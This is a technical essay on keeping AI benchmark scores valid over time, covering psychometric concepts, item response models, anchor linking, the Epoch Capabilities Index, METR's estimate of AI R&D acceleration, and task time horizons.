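# Keeping AI tests valid while the tested systems and the threats against them change

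## What a valid test is, and what changes when the tested system improves

Developers, regulators and customers judge AI systems largely by tests. Such a test, usually called a benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks on which a system earns a score. People care about the score because they infer from it, for example, that a model can do a software engineer's work or that it will refuse to help with a crime. These inferences can go wrong when the system changes, when the questions turn up in its training data, or when attackers change their methods. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, have dealt with similar problems in testing people for about a century, and most of the vocabulary here comes from their field.

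A test score can go out of date within months, as it did for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that ran the first public version of ChatGPT. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report the "safety ability" of four versions of the model. The estimates come from an item response model, a statistical model that infers an unobserved ability, θ, from a pattern of passes and failures, here on a safety benchmark. Truong and colleagues date the versions to January, March, June and November 2023 and put θ at −0.63, 0.79, 0.99 and 0.02. By the usual convention, zero is the average system and one unit is a standard deviation, so the fall of 0.97 after June is large. Testing only in June would have recorded the highest score of the four and missed the fall.

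The first date is probably a slip. The version with the label 0125 came out in January 2024, according to both OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) and Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)*. In the corrected order θ runs 0.79, 0.99, 0.02, −0.63. The steep early rise disappears, the decline spans two updates, and a test in June alone still misses it. This order also fits what Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark of 5,694 risky requests: across the same four versions, the average refusal rate fell from above 60% in the older ones to below 40% in the newest. (The two results may not be independent, since Truong and colleagues use AIR-Bench elsewhere in their paper. They also give the four estimates without standard errors, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.99 could be noise.)

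OpenAI told customers who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" that it would move them automatically from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. If the correction is right, those customers would have gone from the top of the corrected series to the bottom without changing their own code, which is a worse outcome than the original series suggests.

Zeng and colleagues count a refusal as the safe answer, but part of the decline in refusals may come from OpenAI changing its mind about what the model should refuse. OpenAI had meanwhile removed military uses from the list of specific bans in its usage policy, and the two newer versions refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. The refusal rate alone therefore can't show whether the model became less safe.

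### Construct, item, reliability, validity

An item is one question or task in a test. A construct is the ability or property that the test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's classic 1955 definition, quoted in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (Shaw and Crisp, 2011), is "some postulated attribute of people assumed to be reflected in test performance". The attribute is "postulated" because nobody observes a construct directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, with criteria, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions.

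Reliability is the consistency of scores. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in *AI Measurement Science*, define it as a share of variance, which in simplified form is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{systems}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{systems}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{systems}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between the systems and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ the variance due to everything that would come out differently on a rerun. With values of 80 and 20 the reliability is 0.8. Suppose the systems all improve until they score within a few points of each other, so that the 80 shrinks to 5 while the error stays put. Reliability is now 0.2, on the same items. A test can lose its power to rank systems without anyone editing it.

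A highly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and such a judge may consistently favour whichever answer it reads first. Truong and Koyejo point out that this kind of bias is perfectly reliable, so reliability analysis does not detect it.

A test is valid when its score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Early theorists treated validity as a fixed property of a test, expressed as a correlation with some outside measure. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is "valid for anything with which it correlates". This works when the outside measure is known to be sound, which is not the case for most interesting abilities. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the claim that a test measures a given construct as a scientific hypothesis. Testers would define the construct, state what it should and should not relate to, and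 check those predictions. Shaw and Crisp describe how, over the following decades, theorists came to see that validation examines the inference drawn from the score.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the standard statement of this view. Validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. It is "not a property of the test or assessment as such", because a score also depends on who answers the items and in what setting. Evidence from one population and setting may therefore not hold for another. Messick concludes that validation never finishes. This matters more for AI systems than it did for schoolchildren, since every new version is a new kind of test-taker.

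The GPT-3.5 case shows why the same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. There is good support for the claim that the newest version refuses fewer of these prompts, but the claim that it is less safe needs much more evidence, including reasons to think that refusing is the right response to each prompt and that safety consists mostly of refusals. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. Models that did well on two prominent tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.77 and −0.67. A single factor accounted for only 47% of the variance between models, while three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and handling of harm in context) accounted for 77%. A model whose refusal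 score falls may therefore also have become more willing to answer harmless questions, and it is doubtful that safety is a single ability. Truong and colleagues themselves place safety evaluation outside their framework on the ground that the correct response depends on context and values, even though the example they chose is about safety.

Theorists disagree about what validity requires. Truong and Koyejo adopt a demanding standard, under which the attribute must exist and must cause the answers. They add that response data alone can never establish this, because different causal structures can produce the same answers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three rival frameworks and favors Cronbach and Meehl's web of expected relationships. The dispute matters less for the problem of changing systems,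 because on any of these accounts a tester has to show that a score means the same thing in October as it did in March.

### What can move between two tests

The system can change between test sessions, through further training or an unannounced swap of versions. K-12 Dive, an education news outlet, reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from nearly 98% in March to 2% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose by nearly 80 percentage points. These changes could reflect a real loss and gain in arithmetic ability, but they would also appear if most of the test numbers were prime and each model had only switched its usual answer. To detect unannounced swaps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose storing a model's answers to a chosen set of items, measuring how often its answers change on a rerun, and comparing later answers against that baseline.

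A system can also change within a session. A language model that sees worked examples or feedback in its context may do better on the next item, but it loses this gain when the context is cleared. Truong and colleagues separate this within-session change from between-session change because the two need different models of ability and often cannot be distinguished from the answers alone.

Test items can leak, become too easy, or contain errors. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in training data, has an exact precedent in human testing. Messick calls it construct-irrelevant easiness and gives the example of pupils who already know a reading-comprehension passage well, so their scores overstate how well they read. Saturation occurs when the leading systems pass nearly every item, so further improvement barely changes their scores. Truong and colleagues cite a count of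 errors in about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They report that removing these items lifts the model DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among eleven. Removal alone cannot explain its new score of 94.6%, because it scored 80.9% on the full set and could reach at most 88.7% even if it had failed every deleted item.

The harness is the software, tools, prompts and budget with which a model takes a test. Small choices in the harness affect the score. Zeng and colleagues recorded a refusal whenever Google's own safety filter blocked a request, so the Gemini scores in AIR-Bench measure the model and the filter together. Google could raise or lower those scores by adjusting the filter without changing the model.

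Test results also depend on the scorer. AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge, which agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That figure applies only to one judge at one date. If the developer updates the judge model, scores can change even if the tested system has not.

Finally, attackers change too, and unlike the other changes, theirs have a purpose. Someone trying to get past a safeguard studies it and adjusts. *Design*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's book, distinguishes measurement error, which is random, from ordinary threats to validity, which are systematic but unintended, and from strategic manipulation, which is deliberate and responds to the measurement itself. A defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may still fail against real attackers, who can try attacks that aren't on it.

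### Splitting up a change in score

Write $m(\theta, I, H, S)$ for the average score that a system of ability θ would get on items $I$ in harness $H$ with scorer $S$. An observed score $Y$ is this average plus sampling error ε, which comes from the finite number of items and the randomness in a model's answers. The change between two occasions is then

$$Y_2 - Y_1 = \Delta_{\text{true}} + \Delta_{\text{items}} + \Delta_{\text{harness}} + \Delta_{\text{scorer}} + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

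The true-change term is what the new ability would have gained under the old conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} = m(\theta_2, I_1, H_1, S_1) - m(\theta_1, I_1, H_1, S_1)$$

Each later term gives the effect of replacing one more condition, first the items, then the harness, then the scorer. A leak belongs in the items term even if the test's wording has not changed, because it makes the items easier for this system than its ability would warrant. In a robustness test, attacks take the place of items, so a change of attackers belongs in that term. The terms add up exactly to the total change, but the size of each depends somewhat on the order of the replacements, since a harness with better tools may help a strong system more than a weak one.

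Suppose a system goes from 60% to 70% on a test of 200 items. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

or 4.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. That is about all the comparison can tell anyone. Ten points of true improvement would produce it. So would four points of improvement, three from leaked items, two from a better prompt and one from a more lenient judge, and so would a system that got slightly worse while half the test leaked. There is one equation and there are four unknowns. A test of 20,000 items would shrink the sampling error to almost nothing and leave the other terms exactly where they were.

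A tester can measure some of the terms with extra work. Having the new judge score the old system's stored answers shows how much the judge has changed, and running the old system in the new harness shows the effect of the harness. These checks cost little compared with training a model, yet Truong and colleagues observe that developers routinely release new versions without them and that benchmarks are rarely rerun on old models. Outsiders can run the old system only until the company withdraws it. Leaks are harder to measure, because rerunning the old system does not expose them if the leaked items entered only the new system's training data. To detect those leaks, the tester needs items that are new to both systems.

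Two measurements also show only the net change, not how the value moved in between, even if every nuisance term is zero. In the corrected GPT-3.5 series, comparing March with November 2023 shows a fall of 0.77 but not the June peak.

### Measurement invariance

The condition that would make scores comparable across systems and dates is measurement invariance. In plain words, an item must relate to ability in the same way for every system and at every date, so that two systems of equal ability have an equal chance of passing it, whoever built them and whenever they took the test:

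$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta, \text{system}, \text{date}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \theta)$$

A test problem is flawed if systems of equal ability have unequal chances of passing it, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Unequal scores alone don't show this flaw, since systems may simply differ in ability. Suppose two models are equally good at mathematics, but one passes a problem 95% of the time because the solution was in its training data, while the other passes it 50% of the time. The problem no longer measures mathematics in both models. Truong and colleagues expect this to be a bigger worry for AI than for people, because models differ in architecture, data and training method far more than students taking a school exam do.

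Statistical checks can find an item whose difficulty has drifted relative to the others, but not a drift that all the items share. In the simplest item response model, the chance of passing an item depends only on θ − z, where θ is ability and z is the item's difficulty. Raising θ by some amount therefore gives the same predicted answers as lowering every z by that amount. If a leak makes the whole test uniformly easier, response data from that test cannot distinguish the leak from progress. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the test, such as results on items known to be secure.

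Testers disagree about where that outside help should come from. Keeping old items makes scores comparable over time but gives the items longer to leak, while replacing them guards against leaks but weakens the link to earlier scores. Testers therefore disagree about whether to maintain a common scale through a core of shared items or to replace the abstract scale with an external measure, such as the time a skilled person needs for the same task. They also disagree about whether to treat ability as fixed during a test or model it as changing, which requires more assumptions. Other open questions are how much of a higher score should count as growth in ability before new items confirm it, and how much of that growth carries over to work outside the test. For attacks, testers disagree about whether to measure the worst a determined attacker can do to a particular defence or the harm expected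 from the mix of attacks it will face, which someone would first have to forecast.

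## Putting old and new tests on one scale

Suppose a model from 2023 scored 70% on a test that current models pass almost completely, and a current model scores 40% on a harder test that the old model never took. The two percentages don't show how far apart the models are. The standard solution in psychometrics is linking, which means placing scores from different tests on one scale. Examination boards use it to compare candidates who sat different exams. Linking requires a mathematical model of how ability and difficulty together affect whether an answer is right.

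### Ability and difficulty in the same units

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest such model in 1960:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty (written z in the previous section). A system whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7, so the chance of passing rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%.

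The attraction of the model lies in what happens when two systems take the same item. The logarithm of the odds of passing is θ − b for each of them, so b drops out of the difference, and the gap between the systems comes out the same on every item. Percentages behave quite differently:

| Item difficulty b | System A (θ = 1) | System B (θ = 0) | Gap in percentage points | Gap in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
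| −3 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 | 1 |
| 0 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 | 1 |

A's lead in percentage points is eight times as large on the middle item as on the easy one, although neither system has changed, while its lead in θ is always 1. The best argument for linking is that, if the model fits, it doesn't matter which items a system took, and a tester can retire a worn-out test without losing the history of results.

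Real items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The usual extension gives each item a discrimination, a:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A system one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time when a = 2 and 62% of the time when a = 0.5. The extension fits real data better, but it weakens the property in the table. The gap in log-odds between two systems is now their gap in ability multiplied by a, so it varies from item to item. Followers of Rasch prefer to throw out items that don't fit the simpler model, while most others keep them and estimate a.

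Both versions assume that all the answers depend on a single ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) cautions that testers have to check this assumption for each test. It fails for the safety benchmarks in the previous section, which needed three factors.

### Why a saturated test stops measuring

The same formula shows how much one answer reveals about ability. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and write p for the chance of passing under the Rasch model. The log-likelihood of the answer is

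$$\ell(\theta) = x \ln p + (1-x)\ln(1-p)$$

Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the first derivative simplifies to x − p and the second to −p(1 − p). The second derivative measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, that is, how strongly the answer favours some values of θ over others. Statisticians call its size the item's information:

$$I(\theta) = p(1-p)$$

(With discrimination, it is a²p(1 − p).) Information is greatest at p = 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, which is intuitive: nobody learns much from an answer they could have predicted. It also adds up across items, so the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly

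$$SE(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

If a system passes each of 100 items half the time, the information is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. If the system improves until it passes each item with probability 0.98, the information drops to 1.96 and the standard error rises to about 0.71. The tester would then need about 1,275 such items to bring the standard error back to 0.20.

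Suppose two leading models really differ by half a unit. On the well-matched test, their estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.28, so a careful tester would probably notice it. On the saturated test, the standard error is about 1.0, so the gap can't be distinguished from noise. Small score changes near the top also produce large changes in estimated ability. One more right answer out of 100, from 98% to 99%, adds 0.70 units, as much as going from 50% to 67%.

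Faulty items make this worse. Suppose no system can pass the 8.8% of GSM8K items that Truong and colleagues describe as containing errors, and the remaining items are equally difficult. A perfect system then scores 91.2%, which the Rasch formula converts to an ability only 2.3 units above the items' difficulty, although the true value has no upper limit.

People keep using saturated tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

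### Linking through anchor items

Anchor items are items that a tester keeps in successive tests to link the scores. Suppose a tester gives an old test to the systems of 2024 and a new test to the systems of 2026, and five items appear in both tests. The tester analyses each batch separately, setting zero at the average system of that year.

| Anchor item | Difficulty on the 2024 scale | Difficulty on the 2026 scale | Difference |
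|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The items themselves are the same, so if they look 1.5 units easier on average, the natural explanation is that the average system has become 1.5 units better. The tester therefore adds 1.5 to every ability on the 2026 scale to convert it to the old scale. A new system with θ = 0.3 on the 2026 scale has θ = 1.8 on the old one, and the tester can predict that it would pass an old item of difficulty 0 about 86% of the time, even if it never took that item.

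Suppose the third anchor leaks into the training data of the new systems and looks 2 units easier than it should. Its 2026 difficulty becomes −3.5, and its difference becomes 3.5. The average difference rises from 1.5 to 1.9. The tester therefore adds an extra 0.4 (2 divided by 5) to the result of every system on the new test, including any that never saw the leaked item, and reports 27% more growth than took place.

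With these numbers the leak is easy to spot, and taking the median difference instead of the mean gives 1.6, which is nearly right. Real difficulty estimates are noisier. The derivation above works equally well with systems and items exchanged, so an item that n systems have answered has a difficulty with a standard error of at least 2/√n. OpenEval, a public archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 items, but the number of models per dataset runs from 11 to 252. With 252 models in each year the five-anchor link has a standard error of about 0.08, and a 2-unit leak sticks out. With 11 it is about 0.38, as large as the damage from the leak, and a 2-unit leak in one anchor is only a little over two standard errors from its neighbours. (Both figures are optimistic, because many models are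 close relatives of one another and don't count as independent test-takers.)

Errors from leaked items also add up along a chain of links. Random errors in successive links partly cancel, but a leak can only make an item look easier. If each of four yearly links contained one such leak, the series would end 1.6 units too high.

School examiners can't retest a 2023 pupil as they were in 2023, but a developer that kept the files of a 2023 model can run exactly the same model on a 2026 test. That model can't have seen the new items in training, so its answers give some evidence of their difficulty that no leak has distorted. However, it will probably fail nearly all of them, and p = 0.02 carries as little information as p = 0.98. The tester then has to link the tests through models of intermediate ability, which again requires a chain.

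Predicting an item's difficulty from its content would remove the need for anchors. Truong and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading-comprehension items, which leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained. They describe the approach as untested for multi-step reasoning and interactive tasks, which most new AI benchmarks contain.

### Choosing items to fit the system

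A tester with a large bank of items on one scale doesn't need to use all of them on every system. In adaptive item selection, the tester starts from a guess at θ, picks the unused item with the highest information at that guess, records the answer, updates the guess, and repeats until the standard error is small enough. Under the Rasch model, the chosen item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The GRE and GMAT, two American admissions tests for graduate study, have worked this way for years.

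Truong and colleagues report that, across 22 benchmarks and 172 language models, adaptive selection recovered the full benchmark's accuracy to within 2% error using 1–18% of the items. On AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark from the previous section, adaptive selection needed about 31 of the 4,985 items to reach 95% reliability, while random selection did not reach that level with 50.

Even with pass rates of exactly one half, 31 Rasch items carry only 7.75 units of information. If abilities have a variance of 1, the reliability is 7.75/8.75, or 89%. To reach the reported 95%, the items need an average discrimination of about 1.6, so the method must have selected items that separate models unusually well. This fits another of the paper's results, that adaptive selection did much worse when restricted to 1% of the bank.

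Adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed from a bank, but it doesn't fix the bank's flaws. If the bank has no items near the ability of the newest systems, the algorithm picks the hardest item available, which gives almost no information about their ability. An adaptive score that closely matches the full benchmark's score also reproduces all the benchmark's faults.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

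Most published AI results consist of one percentage per model and benchmark, without the answers to individual items. The research institute Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from such percentages. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They treat a whole benchmark roughly as the models above treat one item:

$$\text{score}_{mj} \approx \sigma\big(\alpha_j (C_m - D_j)\big)$$

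where C is the capability of model m, D the difficulty of benchmark j, and α the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. Nobody has to run every model on every benchmark, as long as enough of them overlap. The fit also makes no use of release dates or of computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

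A model that has taken both an old and a new benchmark links them on one scale. For example, if the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and steepness 1, a model X that scores 88% on it is at C = 2. If X scores only 12% on the new benchmark, and that benchmark also has steepness 1, its difficulty must be 4. A model Y that scores 50% on the new benchmark is then at C = 4, and the index implies that Y would score 98% on the old one, which it never took.

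If the new benchmark instead has a steepness of 2, the same 12% score puts both its difficulty and Y's capability at 3. Y's lead over X shrinks from 2 units to 1, even though no score has changed. To estimate the steepness, the tester needs at least two models of known capability that score well away from 0 and 100% on the new benchmark. Few such models exist for the newest and hardest benchmarks.

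The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary. For example, multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by a factor and dividing the steepness by the same factor doesn't change any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the unit and zero point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Fitting whole benchmarks also loses detail, since an average doesn't show which items produced a rise. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to a popular knowledge test, on which newer models score markedly higher but the aggregate figures can't show why.

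The structured capabilities model, from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026), differs from the index in two respects. It has room for several abilities, and it uses the size of each model as evidence. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{mk} = \gamma_k \log(\text{size}_m) + u_{mk}, \qquad y_{mj} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\theta_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

The left-hand equation predicts each ability k from model size, with u for whatever size does not explain. The right-hand equation predicts benchmark scores from those abilities, with weights λ and measurement error ε. The model combines the two because a factor fitted to scores alone often measures little more than model size, while scaling laws, which predict scores directly from size and training resources, leave out measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined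 model fitted better than plain factor models, after allowing for complexity, and predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than scaling laws did. It is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because their developers mostly don't publish model sizes.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, computes AECI, its own version of Epoch's index, which also covers internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI gives less weight to mathematics and more to coding and to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

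AECI is central to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed some 15 of its staff. The headline figure, as quoted by The Indian Express, is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own judgement is that the speed-up is around two on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

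The exact ratio matters because Anthropic had tied a safety threshold to it. Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August the company put the speed-up at less than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8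 could not have shown whether the true value was above or below 2.

METR checked the result by changing the statistical method, swapping benchmarks and leaving out particular models. Nearly every version still gave a value of around two, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one benchmark or model.

Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts the scores but interprets the curve differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in scores. If we allow for that jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

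A rough calculation with Anthropic's own figures shows that a jump could matter this much. Anthropic puts the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 index points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above that line. If models appear evenly through a year and one jump of size J comes in the middle, a straight line fitted to that year is steeper by 1.5J per year, here 8.7 points. The trend would seem to rise from 13.6 to 22.3 points a year, a ratio of 1.6, without any lasting change in speed. METR's fit is surely more careful, but the example shows that a single year of data does little to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in speed.

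METR is confident that a faster build-up of training compute did not cause the acceleration. This only partly answers Ord. Compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in lumps, and a one-year window with a lump in it will look steep. (The structured capabilities model would handle the question directly, since a bigger training run would enter through the size equation. An outsider would need to know how big the run was.)

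The models after Mythos provide better evidence against a one-off jump. If there had been only a jump, later models would follow a line parallel to the old one but higher. Zvi argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But there are only three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October, and they sit at the top of the scale, where tests are least informative. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the difficulty in November, writing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the same capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

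Rodriguez also reports a different reply to Ord from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who says the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may well be true, but outsiders then have only METR's word for the rest. One piece of softer evidence was made public. According to The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If progress is only twice as fast as before, either most of that productivity goes into things that don't raise benchmark scores or people are poor judges of their own speed-up.

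### The equal-interval problem

All of this assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the index, just as going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 30 to 31. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI capability has this property. He argues that benchmarks rank systems fairly reliably, but that a small difference in score may reflect a huge difference in real capability, or the reverse. If so, benchmarks can show which system is ahead but not how fast AI is improving.

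The mathematical point is simple. Replace the index θ by g(θ), where g is any function that always increases. Every system keeps its rank. The speed of progress at a given level, though, is multiplied by the slope of g there, so the ratio of two speeds becomes

$$r' = r \times \frac{g'(\theta_{\text{later}})}{g'(\theta_{\text{earlier}})}$$

If g is a straight line, the two slopes cancel and the ratio stays the same, so it doesn't matter that Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 for its two fixed models. With any other g, the ratio can change. Suppose the best systems of three successive years score 1, 2 and 4, so that the second gain is twice the first. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the scores into 0, 1 and 2, and the two gains are equal. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives 2, 4 and 16, and the second gain is six times the first. The systems rank in the same order on all three scales.

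The test answers alone cannot determine the right g either. If someone rescales ability and adjusts the curves that connect it to the chance of passing, the new model predicts exactly the same answers as the old one. The Rasch model gives a reason to prefer one scale, on which a unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every item. When the data show this regularity, it fixes the intervals for those items up to the choice of unit and zero. But the scale describes the odds of passing test items, and equal steps on it may not be equal steps in anything a company or a regulator cares about.

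Defenders of the 1.9 can reasonably reply that the critic has less freedom to choose g than it seems. On the existing scale, progress was close to a straight line for some time and then became steeper. A smooth rescaling can't remove that bend without also changing the earlier line. Suppose the yearly index values are 0, 10, 20 and 40, so that the yearly gain is steady for two years and then doubles. A smooth exponential rescaling can make the last two gains equal, but the three gains then become 0.38, 0.24 and 0.24, which removes the acceleration in the third year and introduces a slowdown in the second. To get a straight line throughout, the critic needs a scale with a kink exactly where the best models happened to be in October 2025, and should have some reason for putting it there.

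At the top of the scale, only the few unsaturated benchmarks carry much information, and the example with model Y showed that a wrong steepness for one new benchmark can double the apparent distance between two models. If the set of informative benchmarks changed around the time of the bend, the length of a unit may have changed too. METR's check with different sets of benchmarks is evidence against this, though it can't rule out an error that the newer benchmarks share. Progress has also differed by subject. Rodriguez notes that METR found little speed-up in mathematics scores, so an index with more mathematics would presumably have shown less acceleration.

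Agreement between measures with different units is stronger evidence of a trend than a tighter confidence interval on one of them would be. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four capability metrics and compared how well each trend predicted held-out data. Three of the four metrics gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. To dismiss this result, a sceptic would have to find a distortion that all three share or a separate one in each.

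Some comparisons don't need equal intervals. If one company takes four months to get from the level of model P to the level of model Q, and another takes eight, the first was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Comparisons between companies are therefore the natural check on METR's figure, and they are less favourable to it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, however, expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced after a partial check with public data. The estimate relies on unreleased models, which have no public rivals at their level and so can't yet be compared this way.

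Another option is to replace abstract units with a measure that already has its own unit, such as revenue. Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. He also explains why this is weak evidence of acceleration. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does.

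The length of task that a system can complete is a more direct candidate, because hours have a meaning outside any test. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into an increase from about 12 hours to 87. Counting that increase as 75 hours or as 2.86 doublings is again a choice of scale. If task length doubles at a steady rate, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours.

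## Expressing ability as the length of task a system can complete

Epoch AI's index is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an employer can't tell what that difference means in practice. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a unit that people already use, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

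METR argues that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one. Longer tasks need more actions, so length should predict failure. In METR's data, the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether agents succeeded at it.

For a test that has to outlast its questions, a more important advantage is that testers can measure how long people take on a task before any AI system has seen it. The linking methods in the previous section need anchor items because they estimate an item's difficulty from the answers of the systems under test. When the old tasks become too easy, testers can write longer ones, time people on them and continue the series without anchors.

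*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls this idea capability anchoring and gives the Lexile Framework for reading as an older example. It also notes that a time horizon covers only tasks with a known human time, while Epoch AI can combine almost any benchmarks in its index. The method also makes the strong assumption that human time tracks difficulty for AI in the same way in every new set of tasks.

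### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the result. In one of the longer tasks, described in emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor.

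Software engineers make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task, with the same instructions and scorer as the AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

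METR fits a curve to the results of each system:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where t is the task's length, h the system's 50% horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the Rasch model again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty now comes from a stopwatch. (The steepness also belongs to the system here, while discrimination in the previous section belonged to the item.)

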